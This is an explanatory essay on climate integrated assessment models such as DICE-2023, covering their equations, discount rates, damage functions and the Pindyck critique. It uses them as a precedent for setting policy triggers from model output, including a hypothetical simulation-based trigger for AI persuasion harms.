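# Climate integrated assessment models as a precedent for setting policy thresholds from models

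## What is an integrated assessment model, and what kinds of threshold can it produce?

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links economic activity, greenhouse gas emissions, the climate and, in some versions, the damage from warming. Economists began building these models in the 1970s. Governments have since used them to put a money value on a tonne of carbon dioxide, compare temperature limits and build scenarios of the coming century.

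The models have had serious critics for much of that time. The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in 2013 that they let a modeller "obtain almost any desired result". Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, quoted that line but defended using the models, arguing that regulators need some number and that the true one is not zero. The underlying question is whether the output of a contested model can justify a number that binds policy. That question matters again now because of proposals to switch on safeguards for artificial intelligence when a simulation of society predicts enough harm.

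### From output to damage and back

The Yale economist William Nordhaus developed the best-known IAM, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, and walking through it shows what "integrated" means.

The model treats the world as a single economy that makes one good from capital and labour. Each dollar of output releases a certain amount of carbon dioxide, minus the share that climate policy removes. A few carbon cycle equations track how much of the gas stays in the air and how much the land and oceans absorb. The share that stays in the air grows as total emissions grow, a feature that earlier versions lacked. More gas in the air traps more heat, and two further equations convert the extra heat into a rise in global average temperature, with a delay because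 the deep ocean warms slowly. A damage function then converts the temperature rise into a percentage loss of output. That loss leaves people less to consume and invest, so the economy starts the next five-year step a little smaller than it would have been, and the calculation repeats.

If the policies of 2023 continue indefinitely, the temperature in the model reaches 3.6 °C above its 1765 level by 2100, and climate damage reduces output that year by 4.4%.

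DICE can also calculate the combination of emissions cuts and investment that gives the highest total welfare over time, with future losses discounted at a yearly rate. Cutting emissions reduces output today but saves output later. Under Barrage and Nordhaus's standard assumptions, warming on the resulting path reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, with damage of 2.3% of output.

Metcalf and Stock's diagram of a generic IAM includes a box for "political response", the step at which governments see the damage and act, but they know of no IAM that contains such a module. Instead, the modeller decides whether governments do nothing, follow the optimal policy, or adopt some package in between. The omission matters for anyone who wants to build a rule on a model, because the rule is itself a political response. Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment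 Models of Climate Change Mitigation* that decision-makers may react to a model's results in ways that change the relationships the modellers wrote into it.

### Two classes of model under one name

DICE is a cost-benefit IAM, which means it compares climate damage with the cost of cutting emissions to find the policy that maximises welfare. The other two that governments have relied on are FUND, by Richard Tol, and PAGE, by Chris Hope. These models are small. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, put the simplest version of DICE at about 240 lines of working code, which can simulate a thousand years in five seconds. A researcher can therefore run it thousands of times with different inputs, which is hard to do with the largest IAMs because they have half a million variables.

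Process-based IAMs, by contrast, represent energy and land use in detail (power stations, fuels, crops, forests) and typically look for the cheapest way to meet a limit chosen in advance. Under a 2 °C limit, for example, coal may be the cheapest source of electricity this decade, but a coal plant built now might have to close early once carbon becomes expensive. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) uses this case to explain how a model with "perfect foresight" avoids building the plant, while a "myopic" model, which solves each period on its own, may build it and face higher costs later. Almost all process-based IAMs leave out the damage that warming does to the economy, so they can't be used to judge whether the 2 °C limit is worth meeting. The IAM Consortium, the modellers' own association, also distinguishes the two classes by whether they feed the effects of climate change back into the economy,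 which cost-benefit models do and process-based models, with few exceptions, do not.

Wilson and colleagues call the shared name confusing, and it harms the debate because people cite criticism of one class of model against the other. Pindyck objected to the damage functions in models that estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, so his objection does not apply to a model without a damage function. A common complaint against process-based IAMs is that they are falsely presented as forecasting technologies and costs a hundred years ahead. Wilson and colleagues answer that these models are "neither predictive nor directive" and serve to inform discussion. That is a fair defence of a scenario, but not of a cost-benefit IAM whose output goes into a regulation as an estimate of actual harm.

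The classes of model are not fully independent. DICE needs a figure for the cost of eliminating emissions altogether, and Barrage and Nordhaus used the median from a comparison of detailed process models, $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050. If the detailed models overestimate that cost, DICE's "optimal" temperature will also be too high. Some criticisms of the detailed models therefore apply to DICE too, but one has to trace how each affects DICE's results.

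### How the models reached government

Accounts of the models' origin differ. Utrecht University's *Why are models so widely used in climate policy?*, which summarises a history by Lisette van Beek and colleagues, traces them to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that simulated world population, resources and pollution. Nordhaus starts with the energy models of the same decade. His own first models, described in a 1975 working paper titled "Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?" and a 1977 article, were energy models that took economic output as an input. Alan Manne then placed an energy system inside a full model of economic growth. Nordhaus adopted a similar growth framework and added equations for carbon and climate to produce DICE around 1990. Meanwhile, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a model by Edmonds and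 Reilly in its first report, according to *Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties*. By the time of Wilson and colleagues' study, an IPCC assessment of ways to limit warming drew on more than a thousand scenarios from 31 process-based IAMs.

American regulators adopted the cost-benefit approach late, under pressure from a court. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks and assigned no value to the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent, because the published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, writing that although the estimates covered a range, the value was "certainly not zero". According to Metcalf and Stock, the agency used a value of $7 a tonne that May, the average of a global estimate of $14 and a low value of zero for damage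 to the United States alone. In 2009 the White House convened a working group to replace such ad hoc values, and in 2010 the group published the first official figures, using DICE, FUND and PAGE.

The 2006 episode shows a problem with using no number when a model is doubtful. Leaving carbon dioxide out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as pricing it at zero.

### Price, limit and trigger

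Policymakers can use a model to set a price, a limit or a trigger. The choice matters a great deal because an error in the model affects each one differently.

In climate policy, an example of a price is the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of all the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with cost-benefit IAMs. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under existing policies. A regulator multiplies such a figure by the tonnes that a rule would save, so a rule that saves a million tonnes has an estimated benefit of $66 million. If the right figure was $60, that estimate is $6 million too high. The error in the benefit is proportional to the error in the price, so a small error may change a close decision but would not change most others.

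In DICE-2023, a policymaker can also miss the optimal carbon price by a wide margin and keep most of the gain. The optimal policy raises world wealth by about $120 trillion over the baseline, with a carbon price of $115 a tonne by 2050. A policy that holds warming below 2 °C needs a price of $200 by then and still raises wealth by about $107 trillion. These results offer no reassurance if the model's account of damage is badly wrong. The $200 is a target-consistent carbon price, the price needed to meet a limit already chosen. Process-based IAMs also produce prices of this sort, from the cost of cutting emissions alone. Two figures that are both called "carbon prices" can therefore measure quite different things.

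A limit is a level that policy undertakes not to cross, such as 2 °C of warming. Governments chose that limit more through scientific advice and diplomacy than through optimisation. Process-based IAMs take the limit as an input, whereas a cost-benefit IAM produces a best temperature as an output. Barrage and Nordhaus's model, DICE, gives 2.6 °C. They explain that damage in DICE rises smoothly with temperature, so 2.1 °C is not much worse than 1.9 °C in the model. To keep the model within the 2 °C limit, they have to add it as a constraint, which they say is equivalent to assuming that damage turns sharply upward at that point. The limit does pass their cost-benefit test if they lower the discount rate to 2% a year or triple the damage function.

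Whether a limit is attainable can depend on the version of the model. Nordhaus reported in 2017 that DICE could not keep warming to 2 °C without technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air by mid-century. The 2023 version can meet the limit with no net removal before 2120. Among other revisions, it lets policy cut methane and other gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide.

A trigger is a stated level of some quantity at which a rule requires action. The 2 °C limit is not a trigger, because crossing it would not by itself oblige any particular government to do anything. Switzerland's levy on heating fuels did have a trigger. By law, the levy would rise automatically from 96 to 120 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide if emissions from those fuels in 2020 were not at least 33% below their 1990 level. They were 31% below, so the higher rate applied from January 2022. The trigger used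 a national emissions statistic, which officials could compile and opponents could check, and no IAM was involved.

A law could use a model's output where the Swiss use a statistic, for example by closing coal plants once the social cost of carbon passes $100 a tonne. DICE-2023 gives $87 for 2020 with a constant discount rate of 3%, which would keep the plants open, and $176 with a rate of 2%, which would close them. The climate and the damage function are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the discount rate, which reflects a judgement about how much the future should count. A dispute over that judgement would otherwise have shifted a price, but here it determines whether the law applies at all. A model therefore has to meet a higher standard near the threshold than it would if its output were only one entry in a sum. This is not an argument against every trigger, since far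 from the threshold even a large error changes nothing.

### The same problem in simulated societies

An AI risk trigger is a rule that requires a developer or a government to act once the estimated harm from an AI system reaches a stated level. The trigger is a risk threshold if it specifies a probability and a size of harm. Companies' current frameworks rely more on capability thresholds, which specify something a system can do.

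The case for simulation is strongest for diffuse harm, which builds up from many small effects across a population, with no single event or step that anyone could block. Warming is diffuse, since no particular tonne of carbon dioxide causes a flood. A gradual change in what a country believes would be another example. The proposed instrument is a social simulation, a computer model of many interacting people, each of whom either follows written rules or is played by a language model. The rule-following kind, called agent-based modelling, is already used in environmental research, though *Simulating institutional heterogeneity in sustainability science* gives its usual scale as the urban area, compared with the global or national scale of IAMs.

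Suppose a regulator fears that a popular chatbot will pull public opinion towards one side of some question, although no single conversation is worth stopping. The regulator requires the developer to simulate 10,000 citizens talking with the chatbot and with each other for a month. If average support for the chatbot's side moves by 5 points or more on a 100-point scale, the developer must restrict political use of the system.

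The simulation also models a chain of effects, from use of the chatbot to conversations, then to changed minds, and then to friends and colleagues. Somewhere in that chain, an equation or a prompted language model determines how much one conversation changes one person's views. That component plays the same role as the damage function in DICE, and the people who build the simulation have to choose its form. The developer has no duty if the result is 4.8 points, but the full duty if it is 5.2. If another plausible assumption about how friends influence each other could move the result from 4.8 to 5.2, the duty would depend on a modelling choice, as in the imaginary coal law.

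## How does a model turn one tonne of carbon dioxide into a price?

A modeller gets the social cost of carbon from DICE-2023 by comparing two futures whose emissions differ by only one tonne of carbon dioxide. The extra tonne very slightly reduces people's consumption, and the price is the discounted sum of those losses.

Two versions of the model share the name. Barrage and Nordhaus published the current one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in March 2024. The version in their April 2023 working paper discounts the future differently and gives somewhat different results, but it is easier to follow by hand because the paper prints the equations with the numbers filled in.

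### From consumption to warming and back

A solver searches for the path that makes total welfare, W, as large as possible:

W = Σ U[c(t)] × L(t) × Π(t), with U[c] = c^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ)

The sum runs over five-year periods t, starting in 2020. L(t) is population, c(t) is consumption per person, and U is the wellbeing, or utility, that one person gets from that consumption. Π(t) is the discount factor, a weight that shrinks as t gets later. φ (phi) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If φ is 1.5, an extra dollar adds about 35% as much wellbeing for one person as for someone half as rich. If φ is 1, it adds half as much, and the formula for U becomes a logarithm.

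Consumption has to come out of output:

Q(t) = [1 − Λ(t)] × [1 − Ω(t)] × A(t) × K(t)^γ × L(t)^(1 − γ)

A(t) is productivity, K(t) is capital (the stock of machines and buildings), L(t) now stands for labour as well as population, and γ, set at 0.3, determines how much capital contributes. Together, these terms give the output of a world without climate change or climate policy. Ω(t) is the fraction of output that warming destroys and Λ(t) is the fraction spent on cutting emissions, so Q(t) is the output that remains. Ω, estimated from a survey of damage studies and two additions to it, is 3.1% at 3 °C of warming and rises with the square of temperature. People consume part of Q and invest the rest, which adds to K.

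*Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) describes DICE as a control problem with two inputs, the share of output saved and the share of emissions cut. Population and productivity follow paths that the modellers fix beforehand.

Emissions depend on output and on policy:

E(t) = [σ(t) × Y(t) + B(t)] × [1 − μ(t)]

Y(t) is output before the deductions, σ(t) is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output, B(t) is emissions from land use, and μ(t) is the share of emissions that policy removes. The working paper's starting values are 0.291 kg per dollar for σ, 5.9 billion tonnes for B and 5% for μ. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), which adds an AI sector to DICE-2023, gives world output in 2020 as about $135 trillion. Together, these values give about 43 billion tonnes, the model's total for that year. Even without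 new policy, σ falls, by 1.5% a year at first.

The carbon dioxide goes into four notional reservoirs that empty at different speeds, and their combined contents give the amount in the air, M(t). In a comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, about 30% of a modest pulse of carbon is still in the air after a century. The extra heat that the planet traps, in watts per square metre, is:

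F(t) = 3.93 × log₂[M(t) / M(1765)] + G(t)

G(t) covers methane and other influences. Each doubling of carbon dioxide therefore adds 3.93 watts. Warming is the sum of two parts, one for the upper ocean and one for the deep ocean, and both follow the same equation with different constants:

T(t + 1) = T(t) × e^(−5/d) + q × F(t + 1) × [1 − e^(−5/d)]

Here d is a delay in years and q is the eventual warming per watt. For the upper ocean d is about 4 and q is 0.44, while for the deep ocean d is 236 and q is 0.324. A doubling of carbon dioxide, if held for long enough, warms the planet by 3.93 × (0.44 + 0.324), or 3.0 °C. The upper-ocean part reaches 71% of its eventual warming in a single five-year step, and the deep-ocean part reaches 2%. A tonne therefore starts causing damage almost at once and is still causing it centuries later, so its price depends heavily on the weight given to later years.

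The last equation is the cost of cutting emissions:

Λ(t) = θ₁(t) × μ(t)^θ₂

θ₁ is the share of output it would take to eliminate emissions completely, 10.9% in 2020 and 2.7% by 2100 as technology improves. The exponent θ₂ is 2.6, which makes the first cuts cheap: at 2020 costs, halving emissions takes 1.8% of output and eliminating them takes 10.9%.

The carbon price follows from this because firms cut emissions until the last tonne avoided costs as much as the price. A little calculus gives that cost as P(t) × μ(t)^1.6, where μ(t) is the fraction of emissions cut and P(t) is the price at which clean technology could replace all fossil fuel ($515 a tonne in 2050). The optimal policy cuts emissions by 39% in 2050, which gives a price of $114, and Barrage and Nordhaus report $115. For the 2 °C limit, a cut of 55% gives $198, and they report $200. A real merit of the model's small size is that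 anyone can check its headline prices with a pocket calculator. Because the price is proportional to P, if P is double its true value, the price of any given cut is also doubled.

### Adding the tonne

In symbols, the social cost of carbon in year t is:

SCC(t) = −[∂W/∂E(t)] / [∂W/∂C(t)]

The top of the fraction is the welfare lost when one more tonne is emitted. The bottom is the welfare gained from one more dollar of total consumption, C, in the same year. Dividing the top by the bottom gives a price in dollars per tonne. The solver calculates both quantities while finding the best path, so Barrage and Nordhaus don't need a second run, but comparing two runs gives the same answer and is easier to picture.

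Modellers first run the model under current policies and record consumption in every period. They then add one tonne of carbon dioxide to emissions in 2020 and run it again. They subtract the second record from the first to get the loss in each period, multiply each loss by its discount factor, and add up the results to get the price.

As a rough example, suppose half the tonne is still in the air in 2050. By the equations above, it causes about 0.4 trillionths of a degree of warming. At 2 °C, damage in DICE is rising at about 1.4% of output per degree. In a $250 trillion economy, nearly double that of 2020, the tonne therefore does about $1.40 of damage that year. Discounted to 2020, this is 37 cents at 4.5% a year and $1.04 at 1%. The gap widens with every later decade, and the price includes damage from many of them.

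The price also depends on the climate policy the model assumes. For a tonne emitted in 2020, it is $66 under current policies and $50 under the optimal policy, because the optimal world is cooler and each bit of extra warming does less harm there. Under a 2 °C limit it is $75, even though that world is cooler still. Once the limit binds, an extra tonne must be offset by an extra cut elsewhere, and the price includes the cost of that cut. The effect is extreme in the 1.5 °C run, which Barrage and Nordhaus regard as infeasible. The price in that run is $3,557, most of which reflects the economic collapse needed to meet the limit.

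Ye and colleagues point out that the social cost of carbon equals the right carbon tax only when policy maximises welfare, though people often treat the two as the same thing. They are equal in that case because, on the optimal path, avoiding the last tonne costs as much as the damage it would have done. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* states this condition for the standard form of DICE. Current policy is far from that path, with an average carbon price in the baseline of $6 a tonne, compared with $66 of damage.

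### Why a later dollar counts for less

*Valuing Climate Damages* (National Academies, 2017) defines the discount rate as the yearly reduction in the value of a future cost or benefit relative to a current one. The reduction compounds, so a small difference in the rate greatly changes the present value of distant damage. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $1,000 / 1.02^100 today, or about $138. At 3% it is worth about $52, and at 5% about $7.60.

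DICE derives its rate from the welfare function. *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation* (2023) sets out the standard derivation, which begins with the value of one more dollar to someone who already consumes c. That value is the slope of U, which is c^(−φ). In the working paper the discount factor is simply (1 + ρ)^(−t), with t in years, where ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference: the rate at which the modeller marks down people's wellbeing merely because they live later. So a dollar in year t adds c(t)^(−φ) × (1 + ρ)^(−t) to welfare, and a dollar today adds c(0)^(−φ). If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, the later dollar is worth this fraction of today's:

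(1 + g)^(−φt) × (1 + ρ)^(−t) ≈ (1 + ρ + φg)^(−t)

The yearly discount rate, r, is therefore:

r = ρ + φ × g

This is the Ramsey rule, which combines two separate reasons for discounting. One is impatience, or indifference towards people not yet alive. The other is that those people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Someone can reject the first reason and still discount at 2% or 3% because of the second.

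In the working paper, ρ is 1% a year and φ is 1.5. The resulting rate averages 3.9% from 2020 to 2100, falling from 4.5% to 3.4% as growth slows. By the Ramsey rule, that average implies growth of about 1.9% a year. This growth figure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The working paper compares its projections with those of the original 1992 DICE model and calls the record on output "a complete disaster". Projected world output in 2100 was $109 trillion in the 1992 model and is $774 trillion in the 2023 model. Part of the gap comes from a change in how economists convert currencies, and the rest comes from different expectations about growth over the coming century.

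For the PNAS version Barrage and Nordhaus replaced ρ with a rate that takes account of risk:

adjusted rate = ρ − ½ × φ² × s² × t + β × π

The middle term is a precaution against uncertainty about the average growth rate over the next century. That uncertainty, s, is set at 1 percentage point, and the term lowers the discount rate a little more each year. The last term raises the discount rate. In it, π is the extra return that investors demand for bearing the risks of the whole economy, 5% a year, and β is the "climate beta", a measure of how far the benefit of cutting emissions shares those risks. *The Climate Beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) defines β as the percentage change in an investment's net benefit when total consumption changes by 1%. If cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in futures where everyone is already rich, β is high and the cuts are poor insurance against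 futures where people are poorer.

Barrage and Nordhaus set β at 0.5. With a risk-free return of 2%, the near-term rate is 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 4.5%. The working paper's values of 1% and 1.5 can't be behind that 2%, because with growth of 2% they would give 4% before any premium for risk. The rate would start at 2% with a β of zero and at 7% with a β of one. That range is wide, and the PNAS article describes the empirical basis for β as thin. Ye and colleagues dropped the whole adjustment because it also changes how much people in the model save, and used a constant ρ of 1.1% with a φ of 1.35. Without AI, their model gives $84 for a tonne emitted in 2025, compared with $78 in the PNAS version. Removing the adjustment made little difference in that case only because the other parameters changed too.

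### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these parameters began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. The Stern Review set ρ at 0.1% a year and φ at 1, so with growth of 1.3%, its discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus's DICE-2007 had a ρ of 1.5% and a φ of 2, so with growth of 2%, its discount rate was 5.5%. The Review put the social cost of carbon at about $85 a tonne, compared with roughly $8 in DICE-2007.

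Stern's reason was ethical. He held that people should not count for less because they are born later, and he discounted future wellbeing by 0.1% a year only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that Stern gives each year's wellbeing 0.999 times the weight of the year before, while Nordhaus's DICE uses 0.985. A person living a century from now therefore gets 90% of the weight of someone alive today under Stern's factor and 22% under Nordhaus's.

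Nordhaus used market data to choose ρ and φ. *Impact of COVID-19 type events on the economy and climate* (2021) explains that in this "descriptive" approach, the modeller picks values that make saving and the return on capital in the model match what economists observe. The rationale is that emissions cuts should be compared with other investments. If ordinary investments earn 5% a year, $7.60 invested today grows to $1,000 in a century, so spending $100 on emissions cuts to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would leave our descendants worse off than investing the $100.

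That argument is good if someone actually makes the investment and hands over the proceeds, but no institution holds a hundred-year fund for the victims of sea-level rise. Market returns also reflect only the preferences of people who are alive to trade, and there are many different returns to choose from. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that it is a "vexing" question which rate to use when investors pay tax on their returns and many consumers can't borrow freely. In their working paper, they call ρ and φ "normative parameters" and then set them to fit interest rates. They cut ρ from 1.5% to 1%, and raised φ slightly from 1.45, because market rates had fallen. Cutting ρ gives more weight to the welfare of future people, and it is hard to see why a fall in market rates would justify that.

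People with Stern's parameters would save much more than real people do. In DICE, this extra saving makes the economy bigger, so emissions start out higher in the PNAS runs with low discount rates. His φ of 1 can also be criticised on ethical grounds, because it gives fairly little weight to inequality. Someone who cares more about the poor than the rich should want a higher φ, and in a growing economy the present generation is poorer than later ones. With a ρ of 0.1% and growth of 2%, a φ of 2.7 brings the discount rate back up to Nordhaus's 5.5%, so treating generations equally does not by itself lead to a high carbon price.

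The discount rates alone don't show the full effect of φ, because damage in DICE is a percentage of output and so grows with the economy. If population is constant, economic growth raises damage by g a year and adds φ × g to the discount rate, so the weight given to a fixed percentage loss falls by only ρ + (φ − 1) × g a year. That is 0.1% for Stern and 3.5% for DICE-2007. A loss of 1% of everyone's consumption a hundred years from now therefore counts for 90% as much as the same loss today under Stern's parameters, and about 3% as much under Nordhaus's.

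Economists as a group fall between the two. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* reports a 2018 survey by Drupp and colleagues in which the median expert favoured a discount rate of 2% and a φ of 1. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.62 percentage points for the rate. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares published estimates of the social cost of carbon with such evidence and finds that they assume too much impatience. Replacing their values of ρ with those of the surveyed experts would raise the median estimate by about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But using the values of φ from a meta-analysis by Havranek would lower the median by about $14. So far, the evidence on these parameters conflicts on whether the published estimates are too low or too high.

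### The same model at other rates

Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE-2023 with constant discount rates from 1% to 5%. The table gives the social cost, in 2019 dollars, of a tonne emitted in 2020, and warming in 2100 relative to 1765. The PNAS temperatures are from the model's official manual. DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results* reprints the manual's results alongside those from its own independent version of the code. In every row except the last, policy is optimal for that row's discount rate.

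| Discounting | Social cost, PNAS | Warming, PNAS | Social cost, working paper | Warming, working paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32 | 2.93 °C | $33 | 3.03 °C |
| 4% | $49 | 2.77 °C | $51 | 2.88 °C |
| 3% | $87 | 2.49 °C | $87 | 2.62 °C |
| 2% | $176 | 2.07 °C | $170 | 2.22 °C |
| 1% | $485 | 1.81 °C | $429 | 1.85 °C |
| Standard, optimal policy | $50 | 2.58 °C | $53 | 2.73 °C |
| Standard, current policies | $66 | 3.55 °C | $61 | 3.80 °C |

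Stern's discount rate of 1.4% falls between the 1% and 2% rows, and Nordhaus's 5.5% is higher than any rate in the table. So even with the same damage function, their prices would differ by more than a factor of five from discounting alone. For comparison, tripling the damage function raises the optimal-policy figure from $50 to $124, a factor of two and a half.

These runs do not fully isolate the effect of the discount rate, because they change several parameters and some starting conditions along with ρ, according to a developer's warning in DICEModel.jl's *The DICEModel Module*. Other models nevertheless support the pattern. Rennert, Errickson, Prest and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, used a separately built model called GIVE and got $185 at a near-term rate of 2%, close to the $176 in the table. Barrage and Nordhaus found the agreement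 between models at a given discount rate surprising. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but less so about the size of the damage, since GIVE's own 5–95% range runs from $44 to $413.

The optimal temperature changes far less than the price. When the discount rate falls from 5% to 1%, the price rises fifteenfold, while warming in 2100 falls by 1.1 °C. This is partly because much of the warming to come is slow, and partly because the modellers capped how fast policy can raise the share of emissions cut, at 12 percentage points every five years. In 2040 the share is 48% in both the 2% and 1% runs because both have hit that cap. Until the 2040s, a price of $485 therefore cannot produce faster cuts in DICE than a price of $176. The narrow range of temperatures depends in part on the modellers' judgement about how fast governments can act.

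Within a year, the revision also halved the estimated cost of holding warming to 2 °C instead of following the model's optimal policy. In the working paper, the 2 °C limit gave up $24 trillion of the $107 trillion gain from the optimal policy. In the PNAS version, it gave up $12 trillion of a $120 trillion gain. Both versions used the same damage function, and the change involved no new evidence about climate damage.

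Modellers can also start with a temperature target and choose discount parameters that produce it. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) did this with DICE, largely by adjusting those parameters until the "optimal" paths met the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. The default settings of the 2016 model, a ρ of 1.5% and a φ of 1.45, gave a discount rate of around 3.1%. Setting ρ to 0.35% and φ to 0.35 gave a rate of about 1.4% and a path that stays well below 2 °C. Setting them to 0.12% and 0.12 gave about 0.6% and a path that returns to 1.5 °C after overshooting it. The study says that it chose these values solely to hit the targets and that they need not make economic sense. DICE still returns an optimum with a φ of 0.12, even though that value implies that an extra dollar adds about 58% as much wellbeing for someone a hundred times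 richer as for the poorer person, compared with 1% under the φ of 1 that the median expert favoured.

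## Where do the damage functions come from, and are they arbitrary?

The damage function in DICE-2023 is one short equation:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the fraction of world output lost, which is 3.12% at 3 °C. Every estimate of climate harm in the model, including the social cost of carbon, depends on the damage function's coefficient and exponent. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics".

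### How the 3.12% was assembled

Barrage and Nordhaus estimated the damage at 3 °C of warming by adding three numbers. The first was a loss of 1.62% of output, from a synthesis of published studies. The second was 1%, from a study by Simon Dietz and colleagues of tipping points, which are large changes in the climate system that are hard to reverse once they begin, such as the loss of an ice sheet. The third was 0.5%, which they chose using their own judgement to allow for uncertainty and for impacts that nobody has yet measured reliably. Dividing the total by 3² gives the coefficient.

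About half of the loss comes from a synthesis of studies, a third from one paper and a sixth from the modellers' opinion. Even the half from the synthesis is incomplete, because the studies mostly leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

Barrage and Nordhaus assume that each of the three parts of the damage function grows with the square of temperature. This is a strange shape for tipping points, which are abrupt by definition, but it makes some sense as an average over many possible tipping points that would be triggered at unknown temperatures. The function also does not depend on how fast the warming arrives or how long it has lasted, although sea level keeps rising for centuries after the air has warmed.

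Barrage and Nordhaus report that the damage coefficient is almost twice as large as in the 2016 version. New damage studies explain only a small part of the increase, raising the synthesis figure from 1.22% to 1.62%. The tipping-point study added more than twice as much as those studies did.

The original function was based on far less evidence. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, describe how Nordhaus derived it. He started from an estimate that 3 °C of warming would cost the United States 0.25% of its income. He raised this to 1% to allow for effects he could not quantify, and then to 1.33% for the world as a whole, because poorer countries depend more on farming and are less able to adapt. Four-fifths of the final figure therefore came from these adjustments. He assumed that damage rises with the square of warming because others had suggested that large climate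 changes would do disproportionate harm.

Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the current equation. They calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C and say that evidence above that range is very limited. They also say the curve does not reflect concerns about thresholds at 1.5 or 2 °C, other than those covered by the tipping-point study. They defend the limited range by arguing that temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. This defence is reasonable at a discount rate of 4.5% but weaker at 1%, because damage in the 22nd century then makes up much more of the price.

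### Pindyck's charge

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, wrote that the damage functions in most IAMs are "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Some of his criticisms have held up better than others.

Pindyck argues that economic theory does not determine the shape of the damage function. He quotes Tol's description of FUND, which introduces equations with the words "The assumed model is". He also argues that no data can fix the coefficients, because studies of weather cover short periods and small fluctuations, and none covers an economy 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C. According to Pindyck, modellers therefore choose coefficients that reproduce the common view of moderate warming, with almost no loss at 1 °C, 1–2% at 2 °C and perhaps 2–4% at 3 or 4 °C.

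He also found that the common view was partly circular. In 2008 Nordhaus had supported his figures by citing an IPCC statement that 4 °C might cost 1–5% of output, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs. The National Academies later pointed out a similar problem with the 2009 version of PAGE, which Hope had calibrated on damage estimates from other models of the same kind. Agreement between PAGE and those models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

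Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, illustrated the problem of shape. Suppose a modeller who has been using a quadratic function comes to believe that damage rises faster than that, and switches to a cubic. No theory or data would rule out the change, and the estimated losses would be very different. (He added that attaching probabilities to the coefficients does not help when the equation itself is a guess.)

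A cubic curve that matches DICE's estimate of 3.12% damage at 3 °C has a coefficient of 0.0312 / 27, or about 0.001156.

| Warming | Loss, quadratic | Loss, cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 5 °C | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 25.0% |

A quadratic and a cubic damage curve based on the same evidence at 3 °C differ by at most 2% of output within Barrage and Nordhaus's range of 1 to 4 °C. At 6 °C, the cubic curve gives twice the loss of the quadratic one.

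The choice of exponent has little effect on the carbon price if warming is held near 2 °C, but a large effect if warming rises well above that. The price depends on the slope of the damage curve, and at 2 °C the two curves happen to have the same slope, 1.4% of output per degree. At 3 °C the cubic is 1.5 times as steep as the quadratic, and at 4 °C it is twice as steep.

The curve's shape affects a trigger differently. If a law required emergency measures once modelled damage passed 5% of output, they would begin at 3.8 °C under the quadratic and 3.5 °C under the cubic. With a 10% threshold, they would begin at 5.4 °C and 4.4 °C. The further a threshold lies from the point where the modeller fitted the curve, the more the trigger temperature depends on the assumed shape.

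Some changes of functional form have little effect on estimated losses. DICE-2007 divided output by 1 plus a quadratic in temperature, while the economist Martin Weitzman proposed an exponential of temperature squared. When both are fitted to a 3.12% loss at 3 °C, the DICE form gives a loss of 11.4% at 6 °C and Weitzman's gives 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for a plain quadratic. Pindyck is right that all these forms are arbitrary, but in this case only the exponent on temperature makes much difference.

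### Sectors, experts and pooled studies

The oldest way to estimate total damage is to put a money value on the harm to each sector, such as farming, coasts and health, and add up the values. Mastrandrea explains in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* that the function in DICE-2007 came from such totals at two temperatures, 2.5 °C and 6 °C. Nordhaus drew a curve through the two totals and through zero. The 6 °C estimate was speculative, but the 2023 version has no separate estimate at that temperature, and its figure comes from the assumption that damage rises with the square of warming.

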